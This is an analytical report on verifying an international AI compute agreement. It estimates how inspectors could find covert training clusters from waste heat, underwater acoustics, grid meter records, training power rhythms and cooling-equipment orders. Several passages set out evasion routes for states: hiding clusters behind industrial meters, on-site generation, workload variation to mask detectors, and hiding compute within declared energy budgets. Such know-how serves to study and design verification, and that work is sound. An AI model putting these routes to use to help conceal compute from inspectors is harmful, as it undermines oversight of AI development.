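In March 2026, a widely reported paper, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), seemed to suggest that even coarse images could reveal data centers. It combined MODIS images from 2004 to 2024 with the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense cities. For each site, it compared the surface temperature in the month the data center opened with the average over the preceding months or years. The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The increase was 1 °C as far as 4.5 km from the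 sites, with some effect up to 10 km away.

A simple heat balance makes it very unlikely that waste heat caused this. If it had, an inspectorate could look for warm patches in free satellite data. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 million square meters, and an outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree of extra warmth, according to the blogger Andy Masley. Keeping the whole circle 1 °C warmer would therefore take about 640 MW, even if all the heat reached the ground. Most sites in the data set draw only 10 to 20 MW, as Judge points out.

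Masley makes the same kind of calculation for a 100 MW site and a circle of 1.6 km. Even if all the heat went into the ground, it would not quite produce the 1.5 °C of warming that Marinoni and colleagues show at that distance. He assumes that 2 to 5% of the heat reaches the ground, which gives 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

Masley's alternative explanation is that the satellite measured buildings instead of waste heat. If roofs and pavement are 20 °C warmer than the grass they replaced, 25,000 square meters of them would raise the average of a 500 m pixel by 2 °C. Other new buildings and roads nearby could explain the warming at greater distances. Masley concedes that this does not explain why the temperature jumps in the month of opening, since builders finish the roof and parking lot earlier. The opening dates in the database may be unreliable. Waste heat explains the jump even less well, because operators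 usually fill a data center with servers over months or years.

Harper (2026), in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, summarizes a later study that compared data centers with control sites, which Marinoni and colleagues had not done. Satellite data covering 13 years and 12 data centers near Tokyo showed that the ground at the sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day after the centers opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to notice, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the warming across the whole cluster stayed below 0.3 °C. The researchers found night warming in drier and continental climates, but it began during construction, before the servers were running.

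The Tokyo results also count against Masley's explanation, at least for sites with pale roofs. So the cause of the 2 °C jump is still unclear, but waste heat can account for very little of it. According to the Tokyo study, warming on such a regional scale would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release.

Data centers warm the air nearby. For Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), researchers drove cars with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four mostly air-cooled sites near Phoenix, which drew from 36 to 169 MW. The cooling units blew out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings. Downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than upwind air on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer at times. The researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 m from the sites. This fits the Tokyo study's estimate that concentrated vents warm the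 air within a few hundred meters by less than 1 °C.

Given this dispute, inspectors should look for hot equipment rather than for warming across a whole district. Coarse thermal images mostly record changes in land cover, which a new warehouse also causes. Temperature sensors on the ground work only within a few hundred meters, so inspectors must already suspect the site and have permission to drive past it. A 10 MW cluster would be even harder to detect with them, because its plume would raise the downwind temperature by only 0.1 or 0.2 °C if the warming shrinks in proportion to power.

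### Clusters under water

Seawater can absorb far more heat than a cluster produces, and it hides the building from cameras. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They estimate its power at 150 to 200 MW, split among 75 to 100 sealed pods that cover 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Nobody has built an underwater data center close to this size. Microsoft's largest trial, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW. A site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, and part of it stands above the water.

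To estimate how much the surface would warm, Teague and colleagues assume that a current carries the heat away and mixes it evenly through the upper layer of the sea. The temperature rise is then

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c \, v \, w \, h},$$

where $P$ is the heat, $c$ the heat that a cubic meter of seawater absorbs per degree (about 4 MJ), $v$ the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the cluster across the current and $h$ the depth of the mixed layer. For 200 MW, a width of 100 m and a depth of 10 m, the warming falls below 0.3 °C once the current exceeds 0.17 meters per second. Sea surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in fairly stable waters, and coastal currents are usually faster than that.

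Calm water warms more. In a current 300 m wide that moves at only 0.005 m/s, 150 MW of waste heat raises the water temperature by 0.68 °C if the heat mixes through a depth of 35 m, and by about 2.4 °C if it mixes through 10 m. A satellite would have a fair chance of detecting the larger increase on a clear day. Teague and colleagues conclude that thermal images are unlikely to reveal a working cluster except in shallow, calm water.

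Their power estimate suits H100 servers but is too high for newer hardware. Based on the designs compared earlier, GB200 racks totaling 100,000 H100e need about 80 MW, which would cut the calm-water warming by nearly half. This reduction comes from more efficient chips rather than denser racks.

Teague and colleagues cite a study that used satellites to track warm water from a much larger source, a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea, for up to 100 km. But a nuclear plant releases about twice its electrical output as heat, and this one discharges it at the surface from a single point.

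HotSat-2's finer pixels may not help much at sea. Its sensor works at wavelengths of 3.7 to 5 micrometers, but measuring sea temperature accurately requires comparing two longer wavelengths to correct for moisture in the air. A plume might still stand out against the water beside it, but only if it were strong.

Sound carries further than warmth. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, 100 or 120 hertz depending on the country. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would be as loud as a single source of 127 to 147 decibels, measured under water at a distance of 1 m. An offshore wind turbine reaches about 156. They assume that a sensor can pick out the hum down to 75 decibels and that the sound weakens by

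$$15 \log_{10} r$$

decibels at a distance of $r$ meters. The detection range is then 3 to 60 km. They narrow this to 5 to 20 km, because the seabed absorbs sound in shallow water and the formula ignores that over long distances. The estimate is rough. An error of 15 decibels, which they consider possible, would change the range tenfold under this formula.

Even 20 km is within the 22 km of sea over which a coastal state has sovereignty, so inspectors would normally need the state's consent to place sensors. The US Navy's long-range listening network would not remove that need, because it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometers. Ships, wind farms, offshore platforms and pumping stations also produce this hum. To confirm that a source was a data center, inspectors would probably have to survey the seabed with sonar, which an agreement would have to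 permit explicitly.

Repairs would be the operator's biggest problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Software can handle some of these, but others require a technician to reseat a connector, clean an optical fiber or replace a part.

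Servers in Microsoft's underwater trial failed at about an eighth of the rate of those on land. But the pod contained no GPUs, and Teague and colleagues note that its dry nitrogen atmosphere would not prevent faults in optical links. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays. Newer chips would help somewhat, because only about 40,000 Blackwell GPUs are needed to provide 100,000 H100e.

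An underwater cluster is easiest to detect during construction. Large pressure-resistant hulls take the same skills as full-size submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can design and build, and the shipyards are visible from space. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that such a cluster needs. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that stops broadcasting. Tracking the ships would not reveal a cable that a state had laid before the agreement, or one that looked like part of a wind farm. Repair ships might still reveal the site later if they kept returning to a place with no declared installation.

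### Clusters underground

Teague and colleagues consider mines and excavated caverns a more likely choice than the seabed, mainly because technicians can walk in. They did not test how easily inspectors could find such sites, but physics sets some limits.

The rock around an underground site cannot absorb the heat of a large cluster for long. If the walls of a tunnel stay 20 °C warmer than the rock behind them for a year, each square meter of wall absorbs roughly 300 MJ. A 10 MW cluster releases about 315 million MJ in that time, so it would need around a million square meters of wall, or 50 km of tunnel measuring 20 m around. In practice, nearly all the heat has to leave through air shafts or water pipes. If the site generates its own electricity from fuel, the generators add more heat and need air for combustion.

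Large working mines move air at rates comparable to the 550 cubic meters per second calculated earlier for 10 MW, so a warm shaft is weak evidence of a cluster at an active mine but would be hard to explain at one its owner has declared closed. A Landsat image would probably miss an opening a few meters across, while a thermal image at 3.5 m resolution might show the warm rim and grille. If water carried the heat away instead, inspectors could look for a steady warm discharge into a nearby river or pond.

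Digging an underground site leaves larger traces than running it. Trucks have to haul away the rock and dump it somewhere, and a new road or tunnel entrance may appear. Radar satellites can also measure small movements of the ground above a new excavation.

Dense racks reduce the amount of digging needed for an underground cluster. At the floor areas calculated earlier, a cavern 5 m high for 10 MW of H100 servers and their cooling plant has a volume of 10,000 cubic meters, and one for GB200 racks about 4,600. But a kilometer of access tunnel, 5 m wide and 5 m high, adds 25,000 cubic meters in either case, so the denser hardware reduces the total by only about 15%. In an existing mine or bunker, both clusters might fit without new excavation, in which case inspectors would have to rely on heat, power and traffic.

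Seismic sensors, which record vibrations in the ground, are most useful during construction. They can detect blasting from kilometers away, although quarries and road builders blast rock too. Once the cluster is running, its pumps, fans and transformers produce a much weaker, steady vibration. Soil and loose rock quickly absorb vibrations at 100 hertz, so sensors would probably have to be within a few hundred meters of the cluster, and nearby traffic or factories could drown out the signal.

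At that range, inspectors need access to the land. One model is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force but would let inspectors use seismic surveys, ground-penetrating radar and gravity measurements within an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers. These instruments can confirm that a hill contains a cavity and that machinery is running inside, but they cannot distinguish AI chips from the pumps of a waterworks or the ventilation of a military bunker. Inspectors would still have to go inside to identify the equipment.

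## Electricity demand as a trace

Walls, rock and seawater can hide a cluster's machines, but the machines still need power, and most sites buy it from a grid operator that meters every customer. Rack density has almost no effect on the metered load. More efficient chips reduce it, but the bigger obstacle for inspectors is that a state hiding a cluster may also control the meter records.

### What the meter records

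US utilities measure electricity at several levels, as Parshall describes. A feeder, the line from a local substation toward its customers, carries about 6 MW on three wires called phases. A transformer near each building lowers the voltage, and a meter records the customer's energy use.

Meter readings can show a load's average size, its shape over the day and its fast swings. Engineers summarize the shape with the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock comes close to 1. A meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, but for a business it usually stores only the energy used in each 15-minute interval. These records therefore show average load and load factor but miss swings that last seconds.

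The average load of a cluster is

$$L = \frac{C}{e} \times u \times \text{PUE},$$

where $C/e$ is the rated IT power, as before, and $u$ the share of it that the hardware really draws. Density again plays no part, so the drop from 128 MW to 66 MW for 100,000 H100e comes entirely from better chips.

Parshall calculates how much power the smallest clusters draw, including cooling. Sixteen H100s use about 16 kW in practice, and cooling adds 60%, for a total of 26 kW. One air-cooled Blackwell server supplies as much computing for 18 kW, and two liquid-cooled GB200 servers do so for 15 kW. All three totals include the same 60% cooling overhead. If liquid cooling cut the overhead to 20%, the GB200 total would fall to about 12 kW, making the load slightly harder to notice.

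### Heavy supply to a small building

Density could still reveal a cluster if its power supply looked too large for its building. At the floor areas calculated earlier, a site with GB200 racks draws about 10,900 watts per square meter of hall and cooling plant, and one with H100 servers draws about 5,100. A utility clerk who compared power supply with floor area would find both sites unusual, unless the operator had rented a much larger building than the racks need.

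The number of transformers a cluster needs depends on its total power, however tightly the operator packs the racks. The ground-mounted transformers that serve large US buildings go up to about 3 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is close to 3 MW here, so a 10 MW cluster needs at least four. A cluster of that size also needs more power than a typical feeder can carry. The median peak load across 559 feeders of one Oregon utility was 6.5 MVA. The operator would have to take over a site that already has a suitable line or request a new one, which creates an application and a construction job. A single GB200 rack uses about 150 kW with cooling and needs only one ordinary transformer.

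### Customers with similar loads

Large, steady loads are less common than large loads in general, but many innocent customers have them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the first range was probably too low because their data missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. The estimate also predates most of the AI building boom.

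The last column of the table gives the number of US sites, excluding data centers and crypto mines, whose average load reaches each level. Parshall gives the bottom figure, and the other two follow from the inspection counts discussed below.

| Steady load | Data centers worldwide (2023 estimate) | Other customers with steady loads | US sites with that average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Crypto mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, the largest hospitals and campuses | About 700 above 16 MW |
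| 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets, telephone exchanges | About 21,000 |
| 100 kW | 10,000–30,000 | Smaller businesses with refrigeration or night shifts | About 235,000 above 128 kW |

Crypto mines are the closest match to AI clusters in electricity demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. Parshall assumes that an agreement would require their owners to declare them along with data centers. Without such a rule, a mine would be excellent cover for an AI cluster because its high power use would not raise suspicion.

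Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that millions of US customers have loads comparable to 100 kW, and conclude that such a load has no distinguishing feature. Their estimate looks too high, because in the survey data Parshall uses, only 943,000 of 5.9 million US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. That is still far too many to visit, but how the load varies over time can narrow the list further.

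### Small clusters on their own meter

In a study published in November 2026, Parshall examines whether grid records could expose a training run that a well-funded private group has split among many small sites in the United States. Each site, or island, holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for several steps, then exchanges its changes with the other islands over ordinary network links. The smallest island in the study has 16 H100s, which matches the draft treaty's threshold.

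An island on a household's meter would be easy to find. It would use as much electricity as about 20 homes, take up at least half the capacity of the transformer that serves a residential street, and probably need a second air conditioner that runs all winter.

Among businesses, a flat load is the better clue. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share holds across the roughly 490,000 US commercial buildings of that size, there would be about 4,000 buildings to visit. A simulation of the national building stock gives fewer than ten, but it assumes standard daily schedules, so it produces hardly any flat loads. The measured sample is also biased, because most of its buildings belong to universities and public bodies. Factories and cold stores that run all night would add to the list.

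An operator could switch the chips off at night to make the site's electricity demand look like an office's. That would halve the computing, so the operator would need twice as many chips, and probably more sites, to do the same work.

Utilities already search their records for hidden loads smaller than this. Sacramento's utility sent police lists of homes that used more than 2,800 kWh a month, an average of 3.8 kW, according to court filings. In Dagestan, engineers cut the internet in two villages and watched the load drop by 3.2 MW as about 900 crypto-mining machines stopped. This method would not work on an AI cluster that trains at a single site, because it can keep running without the internet.

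The largest case is in British Columbia, where indoor cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this power went to 3,000 to 4,800 sites with 20 to 32 kW of lighting each, about the load of a 16-chip island. The utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,100 measurement points to compare the flow into each feeder with the readings of the customer meters below it. It reports that theft fell by more than 80%. However, theft had been declining since 2012 and the feeder comparison started only around 2015, so the new customer meters probably caused most of the drop.

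Comparing the electricity supplied through a feeder with the total metered at its customers reveals only electricity that nobody pays for. A covert cluster that pays its bill raises both totals equally, so the comparison misses it. To find it, someone has to look at the customer's own record and ask why the load is there, which a utility has little reason to do for a paying customer unless a regulator insists.

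### Clusters behind a larger customer's meter

A careful operator would put the cluster behind the meter of a factory or hospital that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes the host's average load must be at least five times the cluster's, because the cluster would raise a smaller host's bill too noticeably.

This leaves few hosts for a frontier-scale run. The study considers a run of $10^{27}$ operations that must finish within about two years, because a longer run would be overtaken by a later one with better hardware and methods. The two-year limit assumes slow progress under an agreement; at today's pace it would be about four and a half months. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, each H100 contributes about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations in two years, so the run needs almost 20,000 of them. Together they average 32 MW with cooling, so a host would have to average about 160 MW.

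About 50 US industrial sites use that much: refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters, chlorine plants and chip factories. Roughly half generate their own power. Such a site could supply 32 MW by cutting its power exports or its production by a fifth, but the grid operator meters exports, and lower production would appear in industry statistics.

On Parshall's assumptions, the same run needs about 110 racks and 17 MW with GB200 hardware, so a host of 85 MW would be large enough. Interpolating between the study's host counts gives about 100 such sites. Better chips therefore double the number of sites inspectors would need to check, though 100 is still manageable.

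Splitting the run into islands opens up far more hosts but also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose $N$ sites could be hosts, $S$ of them hide an island, and a visit to the right site finds the island with probability $d$. To find at least one island with probability $g$, inspectors need about

$$k = \frac{N}{d}\left[1 - (1-g)^{1/S}\right]$$

visits to randomly chosen sites, as long as $k$ is no larger than $N$. A run of $10^{26}$ operations on 16-chip islands needs 131 of them among 235,000 possible hosts. For a 95% chance of a find, inspectors must visit 2.3% of the hosts, or about 5,300 over two years.

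The table shows the number of islands and the yearly inspections needed for a 95% chance, assuming that every visit succeeds and inspectors know the size of the islands.

| Training run | 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ operations | 13 islands, 24,112 visits | 2 islands, 8,239 visits | 1 island, 329 visits |
| $10^{26}$ operations | 131 islands, 2,649 visits | 18 islands, 1,627 visits | 1 island, 329 visits |
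| $10^{27}$ operations | 1,313 islands, 267 visits | 174 islands, 181 visits | 12 islands, 77 visits |

If inspectors do not know the size, the totals rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 visits a year. The US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so Parshall calls the task tractable, if not perfect.

That judgment fits large runs better than small ones. The draft treaty's limit is $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the smallest run in the table. About 20 H100s, or two small islands, could finish a run of that size in two years, and the formula then gives about 91,000 visits a year.

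Better chips also make it harder for inspectors to find covert clusters by their electricity demand. A GB200 rack, equivalent to 182 H100e, needs a host that averages about 770 kW, while the same computing on H100s needs one that averages about 1.5 MW. Interpolation gives roughly 30,000 possible hosts for the rack and 14,000 for the H100s. A run of $10^{26}$ operations takes 11 islands of 182 H100e with either chip, so inspectors need about 3,600 visits a year instead of 1,600. Spreading the Blackwell chips over several racks would change neither number.

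The counts also assume that screening catches every island whose host is less than five times its size. Parshall tested a simple screen that flags a meter when monthly energy rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. When the results were weighted to match US customers, the screen missed 17 to 26% of such islands. Adding those misses back about doubles the number of visits. If only half of the visits to the right sites succeed, the number doubles again, to about 10,000 a year for the $10^{26}$ run on small islands. Better screens might avoid some of these added visits, but any screen that looks for a rise needs records from before the cluster started. A cluster installed before the agreement, or together with a new factory, would never show a rise.

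A 95% chance of discovery may not deter a determined state. By Parshall's reasoning, a rational evader cheats when

$$P(\text{caught}) < \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{penalty}}.$$

With a 95% chance of detection, a state would still cheat if it valued the finished model at more than 19 times the penalty. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many inspections.

### GPUs working in step

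Training makes a cluster's power draw rise and fall because in each step the GPUs calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. The GPUs wait for one another, so they stay in sync and their swings add up. Parshall uses a recording of 16 H100s that fine-tuned a language model in steps of about 10 seconds. In each step, the GPUs together drew about 11 kW for just under 6 seconds and 8.6 kW for the rest. The combined swing was 96 to 97% of the sum of the individual swings.

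Large training runs usually repeat the cycle about once a second, and power drops by around 30% in the communication phase, according to published measurements used for the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). At 30%, the power draw of the racks in a 100,000 H100e cluster would swing by about 38 MW with H100 servers and 20 MW with GB200 racks. The training job sets the timing, so power draw rises and falls together across separate racks, just as it does within one rack.

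Density does concentrate the swing. A GB200 rack would swing by about 36 kW, where a rack of H100 servers would swing by 12 kW. To smooth a cycle completely, a battery or capacitor has to store and release

$$E = s\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,T$$

in every step, where $s$ is the swing, $\rho$ the share of the step at high power and $T$ its length. For 36 kW, two thirds and one second, that is 8 kJ.

The newest racks have some smoothing built in. The power shelves of a GB300 rack store 65 joules per GPU, or 4.7 kJ for all 72, which is over half the energy needed to smooth a one-second power cycle but only about 6% of that needed for a 10-second cycle. GB200-generation chips can also keep their power above a floor of up to 90% of the rated level. This reduces the swing but raises the average load, and in simulation it increased energy use by 10.5%. An inspector would have no reason to find either feature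 suspicious, because both come with the product and grid operators welcome them.

Parshall added recorded training jobs to real load data from two California campuses to test how far upstream a power swing remains visible. A detector found the fine-tuning job in every hour at the meter of a 252 kVA building and at a 1.2 MVA section of the campus network when a 16-chip island drew its power from a single phase. The background load mostly hid the same job when the island spread its load evenly over three phases, as large equipment normally does. Nvidia's layout balances the phases across pairs of racks, so a lone rack would leave some imbalance, but an island with that imbalance still went undetected at the 5.5 MVA campus supply.

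Few utilities could run such a search today. Detecting a 10-second cycle requires a reading at least every 5 seconds, and a one-second cycle requires several readings a second. Parshall found no US utility that streams data this fast from business meters, except in pilot projects. False alarms would also be a problem, since one a day on each of about 200,000 US feeders adds up to 6 million a month. Fast measurements are therefore more useful for checking a building already under suspicion than for searching a country.

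### Inspectors' own meters at declared sites

At a declared data center, inspectors could install a power meter that the operator cannot alter. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site that secretly trains a model while claiming to only answer users' requests. Their detector tracks the rhythm of the training steps in the power readings, even when its frequency drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the detector caught it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

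Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. The strongest version hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector still caught 87% of runs. In a small experiment, that version also needed 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

These results come from simulated power data. The detector also flags any similar rhythm, whether or not the machines are training. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter would remove the rhythm, though inspectors could put a second meter on the battery. A covert site has no inspector's meter, so the method can detect hidden training only at sites the state has declared.

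It is harder to tell how much computing a declared site has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only loose limits on the amount. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On an Nvidia A100, a chip two generations older than Blackwell, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules. Even when the inspector knows that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules. An operator can run the declared work at the low end of the range, let the inspector assume that it ran at the high end, and use the difference in energy for secret work.

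The secret work must fit within both the energy that this frees and the time that the declared work leaves over. If $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, the largest hidden share is

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,s h + b,\; (1-h)\gamma\,\right].$$

Here $s$ measures the uncertainty in the energy cost of declared work, $b$ the uncertainty in idle power, and $\gamma$ how much faster the secret work's number format runs. The measured values are about 2.1 for $s$, 0.26 for $b$ and 2 for $\gamma$. In the worst case, declared work fills 42% of capacity and hidden work could equal up to 116% of the machine's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. Real schedules may not reach this upper limit, but in an experiment Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% while using the same total energy as an honest run.

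The upper limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector reruns the declared work on other hardware, knows the chip's clock speed, and assumes that the hidden work resembles ordinary language-model computation. Inspectors do not yet have a deployable method for learning the clock speed, and rerunning the work helps very little without it. A state with large declared data centers might therefore prefer to hide computing inside them, since this requires no secret building or unexplained power line. An inspector can infer even less about computing from the electricity bill at an undeclared site, because the inspector does not know which chips are drawing the power.

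### Generators and grid records

Koopmanschap and Barten think it is fairly easy to defeat power monitoring at any scale by generating electricity on site. US policies that encourage data centers to bring their own generation may also make private power plants common. Parshall's analysis does not cover off-grid power.

Generating power on site hides a large cluster's demand from the grid but leaves other traces. A diesel plant supplying 10 MW at 40% efficiency burns about 60,000 liters of fuel a day, or roughly two tanker loads. It also gives off 15 MW of waste heat on top of the cluster's 10 MW, which makes the site easier to see in thermal images. Analysts can count gas turbines in aerial photographs, as they did at xAI's site in Memphis. Piped gas avoids the trucks but requires a large gas connection. Solar panels for a steady 10 MW would cover roughly 50 to 100 hectares and need large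 batteries for the night.

A diesel generator powering a single dense rack at 150 kW would burn only about 900 liters a day, so one tanker load could last a month. Many hospitals and factories have backup generators of that size, though few run them continuously.

States that control their own grid data pose a more basic problem. Parshall's results depend on honest US records, a reasonable assumption when a government is searching for private violators at home. But a government that runs the cluster itself can tell the utility to leave the meter out of its records, alter the readings or add the load to a steel mill's account.

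China's ban on cryptocurrency mining gives some idea of how much computing can escape even a state that is trying to enforce its own rules. In 2021 the state grid company in Sichuan flagged 26 mining projects for closure, and the authorities ordered checks of abnormal electricity use. Yet Cambridge researchers attributed 22.3% of the world's bitcoin mining power that September to China, up from almost none in their August data, and took this as a sign of significant underground mining. A government that wanted to conceal its own facilities could presumably hide them much better.

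Foreign inspectors could try to catch false records by comparing a country's total generation with its total consumption, but ordinary losses make the comparison imprecise. In Great Britain, the uncertainty in the yearly loss figure is 0.15 to 0.3% of the electricity distributed. In a country that uses 1,000 TWh a year, 0.15% equals an average of about 170 MW, which is more than a complete GB200 cluster of 100,000 H100e needs.

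Smaller areas allow a sharper comparison, but inspectors would need their own meters at the substations and access to customers' meters. The meters that US grid regions use to bill each other can be accurate to 0.1%. A meter that accurate at a steel mill's connection would measure the mill's total load, but it would not separate the furnaces from a cluster on the same site. To distinguish them, inspectors would have to install meters inside the plant or compare its electricity use with its steel output. They could do this at the few hundred largest industrial sites, which include almost every site big enough to host a $10^{27}$ run at a single location, but not at the tens of thousands of sites that could power one rack.

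## Purchases of cooling and power equipment

A cluster behind a steel mill's meter may never show up in grid records, but its operator still has to buy equipment, and sellers keep records of their sales. In 2024, it was plausible that dense racks needed parts so unusual that ordering them would expose the buyer. That is less plausible now because liquid cooling has become the usual way to cool new AI chips, and most of the special parts reach the buyer already installed in the rack.

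### What the buyer has to order

The parts that cool the chips cost little compared with the chips. Morgan Stanley analysts estimate that the cooling parts in one GB300 rack cost $49,860, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*. That is about $2,260 for each of the 18 computing trays and $1,020 for each of the nine switch trays. A cold plate for a GPU or CPU costs $300. The estimate for a Vera Rubin rack is 12% higher, at $55,710, mainly because its cold plates cost $400 each.

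The cooling parts in a rack make up 1 or 2% of its price, which is several million dollars. The parts for 550 racks, which provide 100,000 H100e, cost about $27 million.

That figure covers only the trays. The next table adds the other equipment for 550 racks. The numbers of CDUs and chillers are scaled up from Vertiv's 48-rack hall, and there are enough transformers for 115 MW from the grid. For cold plates, couplings and CDUs, the table lists the makers that TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) names as leading.

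| Equipment | Number for 550 racks | Arrives inside the rack? | Leading or typical makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | At least 59,000 | Yes | Cooler Master, AVC and Auras (Taiwan), Boyd (US) |
| Quick-disconnect couplings | About 30,000 pairs | Yes | CPC and Parker Hannifin (US), Danfoss (Denmark), Stäubli (Switzerland) |
| Manifolds | 1,100 | Yes | Cooling-parts makers |
| Busbars | 550 | Yes | Electrical-parts makers |
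| Power shelves | 4,400 | Yes | Delta and Lite-On (Taiwan) |
| CDUs | About 140 | Usually not | Delta (Taiwan), Vertiv and Boyd (US) |
| Chillers of 1.5 MW, or dry coolers | About 90 chillers | No | Air-conditioning makers in many countries |
| Transformers of 3 MVA | About 40 | No | Makers in most industrial countries |

The server maker buys the parts in the first five rows and ships them in the finished rack. An inspector who traced a sale of cold plates would therefore reach a server factory, and would then need the record of who bought the racks to find the cluster. That record also leads to the chips, so tracing the cold plates adds nothing.

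Inspectors could use parts suppliers' deliveries to check chip production figures. Jentech, a Taiwanese company, is currently the only supplier of the metal heat spreaders that sit on Rubin chips, according to TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026). Inspectors could compare Jentech's deliveries with the number of Rubin GPUs that Nvidia reports. If Jentech delivered more heat spreaders than the reported GPUs require, that would suggest undeclared chips, though it would not show where they went.

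Unlike the other items in the table, the equipment in the last three rows is ordered separately by the operator or its building contractor. Of this equipment, only the CDU is specific to liquid-cooled computing. Hospitals and factories buy the same chillers and transformers, and so would the operator of an air-cooled cluster. Using dense, liquid-cooled racks therefore adds about 140 distinctive machines, the CDUs, to the order.

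The operator could also replace the CDUs with liquid-to-air radiators. In 2025 TrendForce expected these to be the main solution for the next few years, because many existing buildings lack the necessary water pipes, but it expected systems that reject heat to water to grow rapidly from 2027. An order for liquid-to-air units might therefore look more unusual in 2030 than it does now.

Equipment with a long delivery time can give inspectors early warning, because the order appears in the manufacturer's records well before the cluster exists. Large power transformers have the longest waits, commonly two years or more since the early 2020s. Smaller transformers and cooling units usually arrive within months. The purchase that gives inspectors the most warning therefore depends on the cluster's total power rather than the density of its racks. China, the world's largest producer of transformers,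 would not need to order them from abroad.

To install a cooling loop, pipefitters weld it and flush it clean, and technicians then test for leaks and balance the flow. One rack with its own radiator needs a small crew for a few days, while a hall of 550 racks needs far more people, any of whom might later talk to an inspector.

A government could recruit such a crew from its own data center industry, and the number of people with the right experience is growing with the market. Support from the manufacturer is harder to replace. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* reports that Nvidia told the Financial Times it services only authorized products.

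### From a small market to a large one

According to the research firm TrendForce, the share of AI chips with liquid cooling rose from 14% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. In August 2026, it projected 53% for 2026 and nearly 60% for 2027. In *Containerized data center and liquid cooling development*, DIGITIMES, another research firm, also expects more than half of AI servers to be liquid-cooled in 2026.

A buyer of liquid-cooling equipment no longer necessarily needs it for Nvidia's racks. More than 80% of Google's AI servers use liquid cooling, and AMD is moving to its own liquid-cooled rack, Helios, with large shipments due in 2027. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists rack-scale systems from Amazon, AMD and Google as competitors to Nvidia's, and notes that Google had such a system before Nvidia's GB200.

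TrendForce names four leading makers of cold plates, four of couplings and three of CDUs, so an inspectorate with access to about ten companies' order books would see much of the trade outside China. These companies know their large customers and would probably question a shell company's order for 140 CDUs to be delivered to an unfamiliar address. However, many smaller firms also make cooling equipment, and China has its own suppliers, such as Envicool in Shenzhen, which sells cold plates, manifolds and CDUs.

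As more kinds of buyers order liquid cooling, an order becomes weaker evidence of a covert cluster. A supplier that delivered to a few cloud companies in 2024 now also sells to smaller data center operators, server makers and governments. An order was a reason to ask what the buyer was doing in 2024, but by late 2026 it mostly shows that the buyer runs recent AI chips, which is legal for anyone who declares them.

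### How large a 550-rack order is

IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls an AI data center with 1,000 racks "mid-size" and one with 10,000 large. A cluster of 550 GB200 racks has about half as many racks as the mid-size example.

Its share of yearly world sales can only be estimated roughly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100e with about 3% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million H100e. If manufacturers sold half of this in 2025, and half of those sales were rack-scale systems like the GB200, then they sold 5.5 million H100e in such systems, or about 30,000 racks at 182 H100e per rack.

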